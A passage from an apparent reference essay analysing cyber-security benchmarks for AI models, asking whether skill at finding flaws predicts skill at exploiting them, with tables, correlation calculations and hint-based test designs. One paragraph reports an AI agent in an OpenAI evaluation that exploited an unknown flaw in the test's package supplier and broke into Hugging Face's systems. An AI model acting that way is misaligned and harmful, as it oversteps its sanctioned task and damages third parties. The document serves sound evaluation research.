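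Code execution is also weaker evidence of exploitation skill on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench, because with the V8 sandbox off, a model that gains control of V8's memory doesn't have to break out of anything. Lee and Brumley put ExploitGym's default setting at about the level of their tier 3. Turning the defences on eliminated 112 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes and all 15 of Opus 4.6's. The last column may undercount slightly, because a model could in principle fail with defences off but succeed on another attempt with them on.

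One attack by GPT-5.4 shows that a crash is a poor indicator of what an attacker could achieve. GPT-5.4 was given an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. It found a way to make the same flaw corrupt memory in the normal version, then built a complete attack with defences switched off. When the researchers switched the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code. The flaw was more serious than its crash suggested, though the attack might exaggerate the danger to a real browser.

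Results also differed by target. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, despite trailing it on ordinary programs and V8. 56 flaws were exploited only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. So two models that both write many exploits can succeed on different flaws, and a detection test on browser code might correlate quite differently with exploiting browsers than with exploiting kernels.

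### When the model exploits a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without exploiting the flaw it was given. ExploitGym rightly counts these as failures, since a test of how well a model exploits a given flaw shouldn't reward it for attacking an easier one. But these captures are some of the most relevant results for whether models that are good at finding flaws are also good at exploiting them, because the model usually had to find another flaw and then exploit it.

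Wang and colleagues read such runs and saw two patterns. Most often, the model came across a more useful flaw near the intended one while studying it, for instance in neighbouring code with weaker checks. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was a dead end and looked elsewhere, by auditing the source code or, in a few runs, by using a fuzzer.

The captures are good evidence that a model can detect and exploit a flaw in a single run. They can't show how often this happens, because the benchmark doesn't record the flaws that a model noticed but couldn't exploit. Models may also have remembered some flaws from their training data, since the test uses old versions of well-known software. The strongest models also weren't the ones that relied most on other flaws, which account for 21 of Opus 4.6's 36 captures but only 11 of GPT-5.4's 65.

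Deciding which flaw an attack used takes some judgement, and ExploitGym uses AI judges to do it. On 58 runs that experts had labelled, GPT-5.5's verdicts all matched the experts' labels, while Opus 4.6 wrongly counted two of the 28 attacks that used another flaw as using the intended one. Opus 4.6 was the only judge for the runs of Mythos Preview and of Opus 4.6 itself, so their totals for the intended flaw may be slightly too high, though not by enough to matter for a gap of 157 to 15.

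Counting the extra captures does narrow the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview leads by 157 to 120 on intended flaws, but by only 226 to 210 if any flaw counts. According to Epoch AI, sceptics say that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In ExploitBench's main arm, however, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none.

In July 2026, a model went much further outside its task. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running its own models on the benchmark, without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. While trying to solve it, an agent exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with code packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is another case of a model finding and exploiting a flaw nobody had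 told it about. It also shows why testers have to check how a model got a flag as well as whether it got one.

### Later scores and their ceilings

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. It doesn't say whether these are average shares of the 16 flags or rates of code execution. A perfect score on either measure requires code execution on all 41 flaws, but the other two scores are ambiguous, because a model could earn 70% of the flags while achieving code execution on far fewer than 70% of the flaws.

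OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra had learned about the 41 flaws in training. ExploitBench's changing memory layout stops a model from reusing memorised addresses, but not from remembering how somebody else approached the same flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently, between June and August. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 39% of its attempts on these flaws.

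The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that memory explains the first score, because the newer test requires code execution in official releases of Chrome, which some of its flaws may not allow. Still, a tester who wants to compare current models should prefer the newer flaws, because no model has a perfect score on them and the models are less likely to have been trained on text about them.

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, Mythos 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Mythos 5 28.4% and Opus 5 22.0%. OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit, so these figures aren't comparable with the two-hour results, though it says the limit makes little difference to models this fast.

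The highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown, because nobody has a working exploit for every flaw in it. In the original experiments, the models exploited 239 of the flaws between them, counting some longer runs of six hours. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be about 380 of the 898 flaws, so at least that many can be exploited. Each of the remaining 500 or so may be too hard for current models or impossible to exploit.

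Unexploitable flaws have little effect on how a test ranks models, since they lower every model's score by the same amount. But a bug-by-bug comparison requires flaws that people have already exploited, such as those ExploitGym takes from kernelCTF, Google's programme for exploits of the Linux kernel.

OpenAI's results also show how much the threshold can affect a comparison of two models. On SEC-bench Pro, a newer crash test on V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%, so the two look nearly equal. On the 20 recent V8 flaws, where only code execution counts, GPT-6 Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its runs. The gap may be smaller on the crash test partly because that test is running out of hard cases. But a researcher with only the crash scores would have missed most of the improvement in exploitation.

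### Which threshold to use

A crash is the right threshold for testing whether a model can confirm the bugs it finds. People who run bug-finding systems need to know this because a working proof of concept rules out false alarms. But producing a crash overlaps with detecting the bug, so it is a poor threshold for testing whether models that are good at detection are also good at exploitation.

To rank a group of models, a test needs a threshold that some of them pass and some fail. For the public models of May 2026, that threshold was control inside the V8 sandbox. For the strongest models at the end of the year, it is code execution on recent flaws. A study that follows models over several generations would do better to report every tier, because scores based on a single threshold tend to stay at zero and then jump suddenly, even if the models were improving all along.

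Testers should choose the tier before they see the scores. Otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the correlation they expected.

A test meant to measure what an attacker could do to real users must require code execution with the defences on. Even such a test can leave open whether an attack would still work on a slightly different version of the software or go unnoticed by security tools, as Lee and Brumley note about their own.

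Other types of software need other thresholds. A flaw in a smart contract usually doesn't cause a crash, but it may let someone take money, and the amount is easy to count in a simulation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested models on contracts from 12 real thefts, all reported after the models' training data ended. The models had to find each flaw themselves and then steal the funds. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next best model.

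This result limits how far we can generalise from Peng and colleagues' study, in which all 110 attempts at a full exploit failed. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different contracts and numbers of attempts, but Mythos Preview could clearly both find and exploit vulnerabilities in these 12 contracts. The dollar total is a weaker measure than the number of contracts exploited, because one contract that holds a lot of money can dominate it. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead in dollars to the fact that it was the only model to exploit every contract.

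The best available design for a direct comparison with an audit of V8 code is to apply ExploitBench's ladder to the flaws the audit covers. The tester should run the model against the standard defences and record the highest tier it reaches on each flaw. Attacks that use a different flaw belong in a separate column, because they are evidence about both finding and exploiting flaws.

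## Correlating the two scores across models

When the same configurations have been tested on both detection and exploitation, the correlation between their scores can show only whether the two skills go together across models. At least three benchmarks have enough published paired scores to calculate one. The correlations in this section are this reference's own calculations from those scores. They range from about zero to 0.79, and the low ones are much weaker evidence than they look.

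### EVMbench and its re-evaluation

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes the three tasks in EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark from OpenAI and two partners. In Detect, the model audits contracts and is scored on the share of flaws reported by human auditors that it finds. In Patch, it has to remove a flaw without breaking the contract. In Exploit, it tries to drain funds from contracts running on a private test blockchain, and a program then replays its transactions and checks the balances. Most of the flaws come from Code4rena, a site where auditors compete to find flaws in contracts.

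In Exploit, the model gets no description of the flaw by default. This is a zero-day test, so the model must find the flaw before it can exploit it, and this design produces some correlation between Exploit and Detect scores.

Detect partly measures thoroughness. OpenAI noticed that models sometimes stop after finding one flaw in Detect, while in Exploit they have an explicit goal and can keep going until the funds are gone. A model that is good at recognising flaws could therefore score badly on Detect because it stopped early.

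Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark in late February and early March 2026. They left out Patch because the original results suggested that most of its difficulty lies in finding the flaw. They ran all 26 configurations on Detect, which has 120 flaws in 40 projects, and 15 of them also on Exploit, which has 24 flaws in 16 tasks and gives partial credit for draining some of the money. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the Gemini models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. In the table, "low" to "xhigh" are settings of reasoning effort, and tied configurations share the average of their ranks.

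| Configuration | Flaws detected (of 120) | Detect rank | Exploit points (of 24) | Exploit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 5 | 14.67 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 1 | 14.00 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 14 | 11.93 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 30 | 11 | 11.00 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 15 | 11.00 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 8 | 10.00 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 13 | 9.94 | 7 |
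| GPT-5.2, low | 29 | 12 | 9.00 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 4 | 8.67 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 3 | 7.67 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 34 | 6.5 | 7.00 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 7.00 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 34 | 6.5 | 5.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra tools | 45 | 2 | 5.00 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 31 | 10 | 4.00 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on Detect and second on Exploit. Gemini 3 Pro is last on Detect but joint fourth on Exploit, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranks higher on Detect than on Exploit. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on the other. They suggest that exploitation may reward building transactions precisely, while detection rewards a broad understanding of code. This explanation may be right, but the scores don't test it.

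### Calculating the correlation

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how close the points come to a straight line when one score is plotted against the other. Call a configuration's detection score x and its exploitation score y, and write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all configurations. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where Σ means adding up over the configurations. A configuration that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, adds to the top half of the formula. One that is above average on one test and below on the other subtracts from it. The bottom half only scales the result so that it stays between −1 and 1.

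The averages are 34.1 flaws and 9.1 points. Opus 4.6 is 22.9 flaws and 4.9 points above average, so it contributes the product, 112. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools is 10.9 flaws above average but 4.1 points below, so it contributes −45. The 15 contributions add up to 16.8, and dividing by 386.6 gives r = 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

That figure depends heavily on one model. Without Opus 4.6, r falls to −0.42.

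Rank correlation is less sensitive to a single extreme score, because it uses only the order of the configurations. If d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks and n is the number of configurations, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences in the table add up to 663, which gives 1 − 3,978 ÷ 3,360 = −0.18. (The formula is slightly off when there are ties, and an exact calculation gives −0.19.)

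Thoroughness doesn't seem to explain the lack of a relationship. Pearson's r is −0.06 when the detection score is the number of projects in which a configuration found at least one flaw, a measure that stopping early lowers only slightly.

With only 15 configurations, r could easily have come out near zero by chance. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95% interval, whose method would capture the true correlation in about 95% of repeated studies. The method converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), and converts the two ends back to correlations. Here the interval runs from −0.48 to 0.54.

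Even that interval is too narrow, because the method assumes 15 independent cases, and eight of the 15 are settings of two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Averaging over each model's settings leaves eight models, with r = 0.22 and an interval from −0.57 to 0.80. The data therefore fit a strong positive correlation about as well as no correlation, and they are also consistent with a fairly strong negative one.

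### Noise in the scores

Most configurations were run only once on each test, and several signs suggest that the scores would change on a second run. GPT-5.2 scored 9, 4, 5.67 and 7 points on Exploit as its reasoning effort rose from low to xhigh. Chance explains this pattern at least as well as Peng and colleagues' interpretation that more effort hurts, because medium effort scored lowest and xhigh beat high. OpenAI reported 71.0% on Exploit for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, while Peng and colleagues got between 41.4% and 49.7% with the same model and scaffold. They accessed every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and they acknowledge that such services may not always supply the named model.

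The list of flaws is another source of noise. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked the newest part of EVMbench and judged at least four of its "high-severity" flaws to be invalid. One supposed attack depended on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's version of the Solidity language cancels the transaction when that happens. A model that correctly dismissed all four would lose four points on Detect, which is the gap between joint sixth and joint fourteenth place among the 26 configurations.

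Judging errors are a smaller concern. In a check, GPT-5, which judged the reports, accepted all 120 correct findings and only 3 of 120 incorrect ones.

Eight configurations took EVMbench's Detect task and also tried to detect the flaws behind the 22 recent thefts that Peng and colleagues collected. The correlation between those two scores is only about 0.2. If two tests of the same skill correlate this weakly, a correlation of 0.04 between tests of different skills can't show that the skills are unrelated.

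Psychologists have a standard formula for this problem. The reliability of a test is the correlation that we would expect between two equivalent versions of it. Unreliable tests pull a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3.

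A rough estimate of reliability for EVMbench assumes that a configuration has the same chance of exploiting each of the 24 flaws and that attempts are independent. An average score of 38% would then have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from luck alone. The 15 exploitation scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, so luck could account for more than half of their variance, and their reliability would be about 0.4. The same method gives about 0.7 for Detect, which has five times as many flaws.

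These noise estimates are crude. They overstate the noise because some flaws are much easier than others (three of the 16 Exploit tasks were not passed by any configuration), and they understate it because results for flaws in the same contract tend to be similar. If the estimates are right, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.26.

Dividing the observed correlation of 0.04 by √(0.4 × 0.7) to correct for noise gives 0.08, which is still close to zero. The same correction widens the 95% interval to about −0.9 to 1, so the result is consistent with nearly any true correlation and doesn't show that noise is hiding a high one.

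Noise also raises the number of models a study needs. A study needs at least 16 independent models for the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 to exclude zero, and at least 44 for an observed correlation of 0.3. There may not be 44 sufficiently different models worth testing, so improving the tests is more practical. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, doubling the number of flaws in it with similar ones raises the reliability to 0.75.

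*CWE-bench* gives an idea of how consistently a larger test can rank agents. It scores auditing and repair together and does not score exploitation. Eleven agents each had four attempts at each of 250 tasks. Their rankings on the 100 public tasks and the 150 private ones were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but a different agent came first on each set.

### A narrow range of models, and different flaws

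The eight models in the re-evaluation came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and most were among the best of their time. A real relationship between the two scores can be hard to see among models this similar. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it is a much poorer guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

Statisticians call this restricted range. If r is the correlation in a broad group of models, and the detection scores in a narrower group spread only u times as widely, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

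r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 in a group of models with half the spread. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter along it. A broader group also has a drawback, because very weak models tend to fail at everything and very strong ones to succeed at everything, so general ability alone can produce a correlation. A later section covers how to allow for this.

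The tests also cover different flaws. Detect includes all 120, but Exploit includes only 24 that the benchmark's makers selected. A configuration could score well on Detect by finding kinds of flaw that Exploit leaves out. Recalculating each detection score on the 24 shared flaws would remove this problem, though a score out of 24 would be noisier.

Memorization could raise the correlation. About 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025, so the models' training data may include the published audit reports. A model that had memorized more of them would probably score higher on both tests.

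### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains paired tasks built from 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward, called a bug bounty, of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it.

In the Exploit task, the agent gets details of the flaw and has to carry out a specified attack, such as deleting a particular project. In the Patch task, it gets details of the flaw and has to fix it. In the Detect task, it gets no details and has to submit a working attack. To check that the attack uses one of the listed flaws, the evaluator runs it against the current version of the system and against patched ones. The attack counts as a detection if it works on the current version but fails on at least one patched version. It also counts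 if it breaks the system in certain obvious ways, such as making the server unavailable.

By the definitions used here, BountyBench's Detect task tests zero-day exploitation, because an agent that found the Lunary flaw and explained it perfectly would still score zero if it wrote no attack.

The study tested eight agents. Three used the companies' own coding tools, and five used a simpler scaffold, which Zhang and colleagues call C-Agent. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

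| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| C-Agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| C-Agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| C-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| C-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| C-Agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

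The correlation between Detect and Exploit scores is r = 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.77, and the rank correlation is 0.24. We would expect a clear positive correlation because both tasks require a working attack. It is probably absent because Detect was too hard for these agents, which succeeded in only 13 of 320 pairings of an agent with a flaw. The best agent succeeded on five flaws, but almost every agent had two or fewer successes, so one lucky find can greatly change an agent's rank.

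Detect correlates much more strongly with Patch, at 0.78, though with only eight agents the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.96. Most of this correlation could come from the agents' scaffolds rather than from a close relationship between the skills of finding and fixing flaws. The three agents with company scaffolds each patched nearly 90% of the flaws and had at least two detections, while the other five did worse at patching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing code help with patching but not necessarily with attacks. If those tools also help an agent search a large codebase, they could improve detection too.

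### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 541 real attacks on smart contracts, avoids some of these problems and gives a very different result. In the detection task, the model gets a contract's address and must identify the vulnerable function and classify the flaw as one of five types. In the exploitation task, which uses 200 cases, the model gets the function and the flaw type and attacks a copy of the blockchain from the time of the theft. Its score is the share of the original thief's profit it takes, up to 100%.

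The exploitation task is therefore a one-day test, so a correlation between these two scores is better evidence that the skills are linked than a correlation from EVMbench's zero-day task.

| Configuration | Detection | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 37.5 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 37.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 33.8 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 32.5 | 43.3 |
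| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 22.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 16.8 | 24.9 |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenCode | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenCode | 4.6 | 12.0 |

On this benchmark, r is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.95, and the rank correlation is 0.77. Each model appears only once, and because the benchmark has hundreds of cases, its scores should be less noisy than EVMbench's. Of the three benchmarks, this one provides the best evidence that models better at detection tend to be better at exploitation.

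Much of the correlation comes from the wide range of ability among the models. Dropping Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, which did badly on both tasks, lowers r to 0.52, and the interval for the remaining eight models includes zero. Among the five best detectors, r is −0.37, so a study of only those five would have found that better detectors tended to be worse at exploitation.

That last number is mostly due to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which detects flaws about as well as GPT-5.5 but takes less than half as much of the available profit. Low spending doesn't explain the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 per exploitation case and GPT-5.5 cost $2.39. The correlation across the other nine configurations is 0.95.

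Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much better at detection than at exploitation in the re-evaluation of EVMbench, where it ran in a different scaffold. Seeing the same gap on two benchmarks is fairly good evidence that this model is better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, at least in smart contracts, whereas a single odd score could be luck. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern in only one set of runs, and Huang and colleagues didn't test that model.

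Memorization may inflate the correlation on CyberChainBench, as it may on EVMbench. The attacks date from 2020 to 2026, and Huang and colleagues took them from a public collection that includes working code for reproducing each one. A model that had seen more of this code in training would have an advantage on both tasks.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how hard each flaw is to exploit, based on the known attack. All ten configurations detected fewer of the medium flaws than of the easy ones, and fewer still of the hard ones. But the four best exploiters scored higher at exploiting medium flaws than easy ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to which flaws are hard for those models to exploit. The detection results are therefore weak evidence that the same flaws are hard both to find and to exploit.

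### Separating the tasks on the same flaws

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose design suits this question better than the three above. It has 72 known flaws in 12 software projects for building or running AI agents, and can test each in three ways. In analysis-only mode, the auditing system reads the code and has to trace how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation, without running anything. In exploit-only mode, it gets that information and has to build the attack. In end-to-end mode, it has to do both without a description of the flaw.

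Analysis-only mode doesn't require an attack, so it avoids the overlap in BountyBench's Detect task. Exploit-only mode doesn't require a search, so it avoids the overlap in EVMbench. Both modes cover the same flaws, and Liang and colleagues ran every condition three times, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary between runs.

The published results can't show a correlation across models because both systems that Liang and colleagues compared used the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex. Their own system succeeded end to end on 59.3% of the flaws and Codex CLI on 38.4%, a difference that can't come from the model. Measuring a correlation would require running more models through the two separate modes. GPT Academic, one of the 12 projects, supplies 22 of the 72 flaws, so a tester should also check that the result holds without it.

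## Giving models hints to see which step fails

When a model fails a zero-day exploit test, a tester can investigate why by giving it the same bug again with hints. For the theatre's ticket program, the first hint might be that the code contains a buffer overflow, the second that the overflow is in the code that handles names, and the third that the program doesn't check a name's length before copying it. A model that succeeds after the second hint had trouble finding the flaw, while one that still fails after the third has trouble building the attack.

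### Two success rates to compare

The method needs two numbers for each model. The unaided rate is the share of bugs that the model exploits when it has to find them itself, and the informed rate is the share that it exploits when it gets a description. Then

search failures = informed rate − unaided rate

construction failures = 100% − informed rate

Suppose two invented models, Wren and Teal, each try to exploit the same 100 bugs with and without a description.

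| Model | Exploited unaided | Exploited when informed | Search failures | Construction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Teal | 20 | 25 | 5 | 75 |

A zero-day test alone would rate the two models as equal. But Wren could exploit four times as many bugs if it were better at finding them, while Teal would gain almost nothing from better search. (Teal may also be unable to find many of its 75 construction failures, but finding them wouldn't be enough.)

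Adding a detection test on the same bugs shows whether a model is more likely to be able to exploit the bugs it finds. Suppose Teal finds 50 of the 100 bugs in an audit, and would find the same 50 during an exploit attempt. The 20 bugs it exploits without hints must all be among those 50, so it can exploit 40% of the bugs it finds. The other 5 bugs it can exploit are among the 50 it misses, so it can exploit only 10% of those. Teal is therefore four times as likely to be able to exploit a bug if it can find it.

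This arithmetic assumes that the hint helps only with the search and that the model attacks the same bug both times. The published experiments don't fully meet either condition.

### Hints on three exploit benchmarks

On EVMbench, extra context raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Peng and colleagues, who quote these results, also give a breakdown for GPT-5.2. It scored 62.5% with no hint, 76.4% with a hint about the broken mechanism, and 95.8% with a further hint about the grading. (The totals differ slightly, probably because one version counts 23 flaws and the other 24.)

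The mechanism hint added 14 points and the grading hint added 19. If the grading hint mainly explained what the grader checks, it didn't help the model find the flaw, so less than half of the improvement came from making the search easier. The experiment is good evidence that context helps GPT-5.2 a lot, but weaker evidence that the model usually fails because it can't find the flaw.

BountyBench, which covers 40 flaws that earned bug bounties, has four levels of information. For the flaw in the Lunary platform that let users delete each other's projects, they are:

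| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| No information | The code, the running server and user logins |
| Weakness type | Also the catalogue entry for this kind of flaw, a way round an authorization check |
| Type and title | Also the bug report's title, which mentions deleting any organisation's project |
| Full report | Also the details of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the exact attack to carry out |

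The first level is BountyBench's Detect task and the last is its Exploit task. The average success rate across the eight agents rose from 4% on Detect to 47% on Exploit, which would mean 43% search failures and 53% construction failures. The split varied a lot between agents. OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI had 35% search failures and 52.5% construction failures, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simpler C-Agent scaffold had 62.5% search failures and 32.5% construction failures.

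At the two middle levels, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents either the weakness type alone or the weakness type and the title. With the type alone, only two of the eight agents had success rates clearly above zero. With the title added, all eight were above zero. Knowing what kind of flaw to look for apparently helped much less than knowing which part of the program it affected.

The full report also helps with construction, because it includes steps to reproduce the flaw. A bare description would probably have led to a lower informed rate and more construction failures. However, the steps don't always work as written. For one flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, the steps involved creating records, but the agent's account could only view them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested its attack, saw the permission error and switched to using existing data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote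 a similar script, submitted it without testing it, and failed. Both models had the same information about the flaw, so they differed in construction.

A hint can also reveal more than the tester intended. The title of one report, about the file-transfer tool curl, contained the flaw's public identifier. Claude Code used it to fetch curl's own web page explaining how the flaw worked. Testers should remove such identifiers from hints or block web access.

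*CVE-Bench*, which tests attacks on 40 flaws in web applications, has only two hint levels, zero-day and one-day. In early 2025 the best agents, all running GPT-4o, exploited up to 13% of the flaws at the zero-day level and 25% at the one-day level. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment shows two ways such a comparison can go wrong.

First, a one-day description may leave much of the search to the agent. One description reports a missing permission check in "multiple functions" of a WordPress plugin but doesn't name any of them. An agent that fails after reading this may never have found the right function, so its failure doesn't necessarily show that it couldn't construct the exploit.

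The second is that an agent may attack a different bug from the one described. CVE-Bench accepts any attack that achieves one of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator. With five attempts, one agent, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions because it found easier flaws than the ones described. In a payroll application, for example, it broke in through the login form, although the described flaw was on another page. For a result like AutoGPT's, the formula would give a negative number of search failures. Testers can avoid this by checking which flaw each attack used, as ExploitGym does.

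### Finding and crashing in CyberGym-E2E

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, make a similar comparison for patching. Their benchmark has 920 memory flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only setting, the agent gets an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash, and has to fix the flaw. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the code and the tools to build it. It must then pass up to four stages, and can reach each one only by passing those before it:

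1. The agent's own input crashes the program.
2. Its patch stops that crash.
3. The patched program still passes the developers' tests.
4. The patch also stops the crash caused by the original input, which shows that the agent fixed the listed flaw.

An agent that passes the first three stages has found and fixed a real flaw, so the benchmark counts it as successful. The fourth stage only records whether that flaw was the listed one.

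| Share of flaws | GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the patch-only setting | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.1% |
| Passed stage 1 | 67.9% | 47.4% | 39.7% |
| Passed stage 2 | 66.2% | 44.3% | 39.5% |
| Passed stage 3 | 65.9% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Passed stage 4 | 22.2% | 20.5% | 15.7% |

Nearly all of the end-to-end failures before stage 4 happened at stage 1. Once GPT-5.4 had crashed a program, for instance, it produced a working patch 97% of the time. The gap between the patch-only and end-to-end settings was even wider for older models on an earlier set of 615 flaws, where Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 82.3% in the patch-only setting but 19.2% end to end. These results also depend on the budget, which was $10 per task. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovering vulnerabilities is the main bottleneck.

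The results don't establish this, because stage 1 merges finding a flaw with crashing the program. An agent that identified the flaw but couldn't build the right input would fail stage 1 just like an agent that found nothing. Shi and colleagues read a sample of 200 runs and saw that some agents located the vulnerable code but couldn't trace the whole path from the input to the crash. They don't report how many agents did this, so the published results don't show how much of the gap comes from search.

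The size of the gap also depends on whether fixing a different flaw counts. GPT-5.4's patch-only rate is 21 points above its stage 3 rate, which counts such fixes, and 65 points above its stage 4 rate, which does not. Only the stage 4 comparison uses the same flaw for both rates. But it understates how well the agents find flaws, because an agent could submit only one finding and could not know which flaw was on the list.

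An intermediate hint would separate finding a flaw from triggering it. A tester could run agents on the same flaws twice, first with no information and then with a description but no crashing input (as in the original CyberGym's main task), and count only crashes caused by the listed flaw. The improvement would mostly reflect how hard the flaws are to find, and the remaining failures would mostly come from the difficulty of triggering a known flaw. The tester could also ask agents to write down what they found before trying to cause a crash, so that a judge could score the finding separately.

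### The dispute over the main bottleneck

EVMbench also concludes that discovery is the main bottleneck, for both attacking and repairing smart contracts. Its evidence on repairs is fairly strong, since GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws in the Patch task when hints identified the broken mechanism. Peng and colleagues argue that their own test on 22 real thefts contradicts the conclusion about attacks. Models detected up to 65% of the flaws but failed in all 110 exploit attempts.

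The exploitation test covered five configurations, including one with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent got a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft and up to six hours to attack it. Agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up data without settling on a plan. They often didn't know enough about the other contracts involved, gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't put together all the steps of the attack. An attack could require getting permission to move tokens, borrowing money and changing the contract's state, all in the right order.

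The detection scores suggest that the agents had found the flaw in many of these failed attempts. In the separate detection test, the same five configurations (one with extra tools) found the flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases. If they did about as well during the exploit attempts, they found the flaw in roughly half of the 110 attempts and still failed. All or nearly all of the agents detected each of six flaws in the detection test, so failure to find the flaw is an especially unlikely explanation for those six.

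But Peng and colleagues never gave the agents a description of the flaw before an exploit attempt. The agents' success rate without a description was zero and their rate with one is unknown, so the formula can't separate failures to find the flaw from failures to build the exploit. Rerunning the test with descriptions would show whether the agents could have exploited the flaws they missed.

The two studies also used different kinds of flaws. EVMbench's exploit tasks use selected flaws in contracts newly set up for the test, while the 22 thefts involved contracts in real use, some of which depended on several others. Finding the flaw could be the main difficulty in EVMbench's tasks, and building the exploit the main difficulty in the thefts. Peng and colleagues come close to this view when they say that the difficulty of exploitation depends on how complex the target is. Their result shows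 that EVMbench's conclusion doesn't hold for all contracts, but it could still hold for EVMbench's own tasks.

### Whether models remember the bugs

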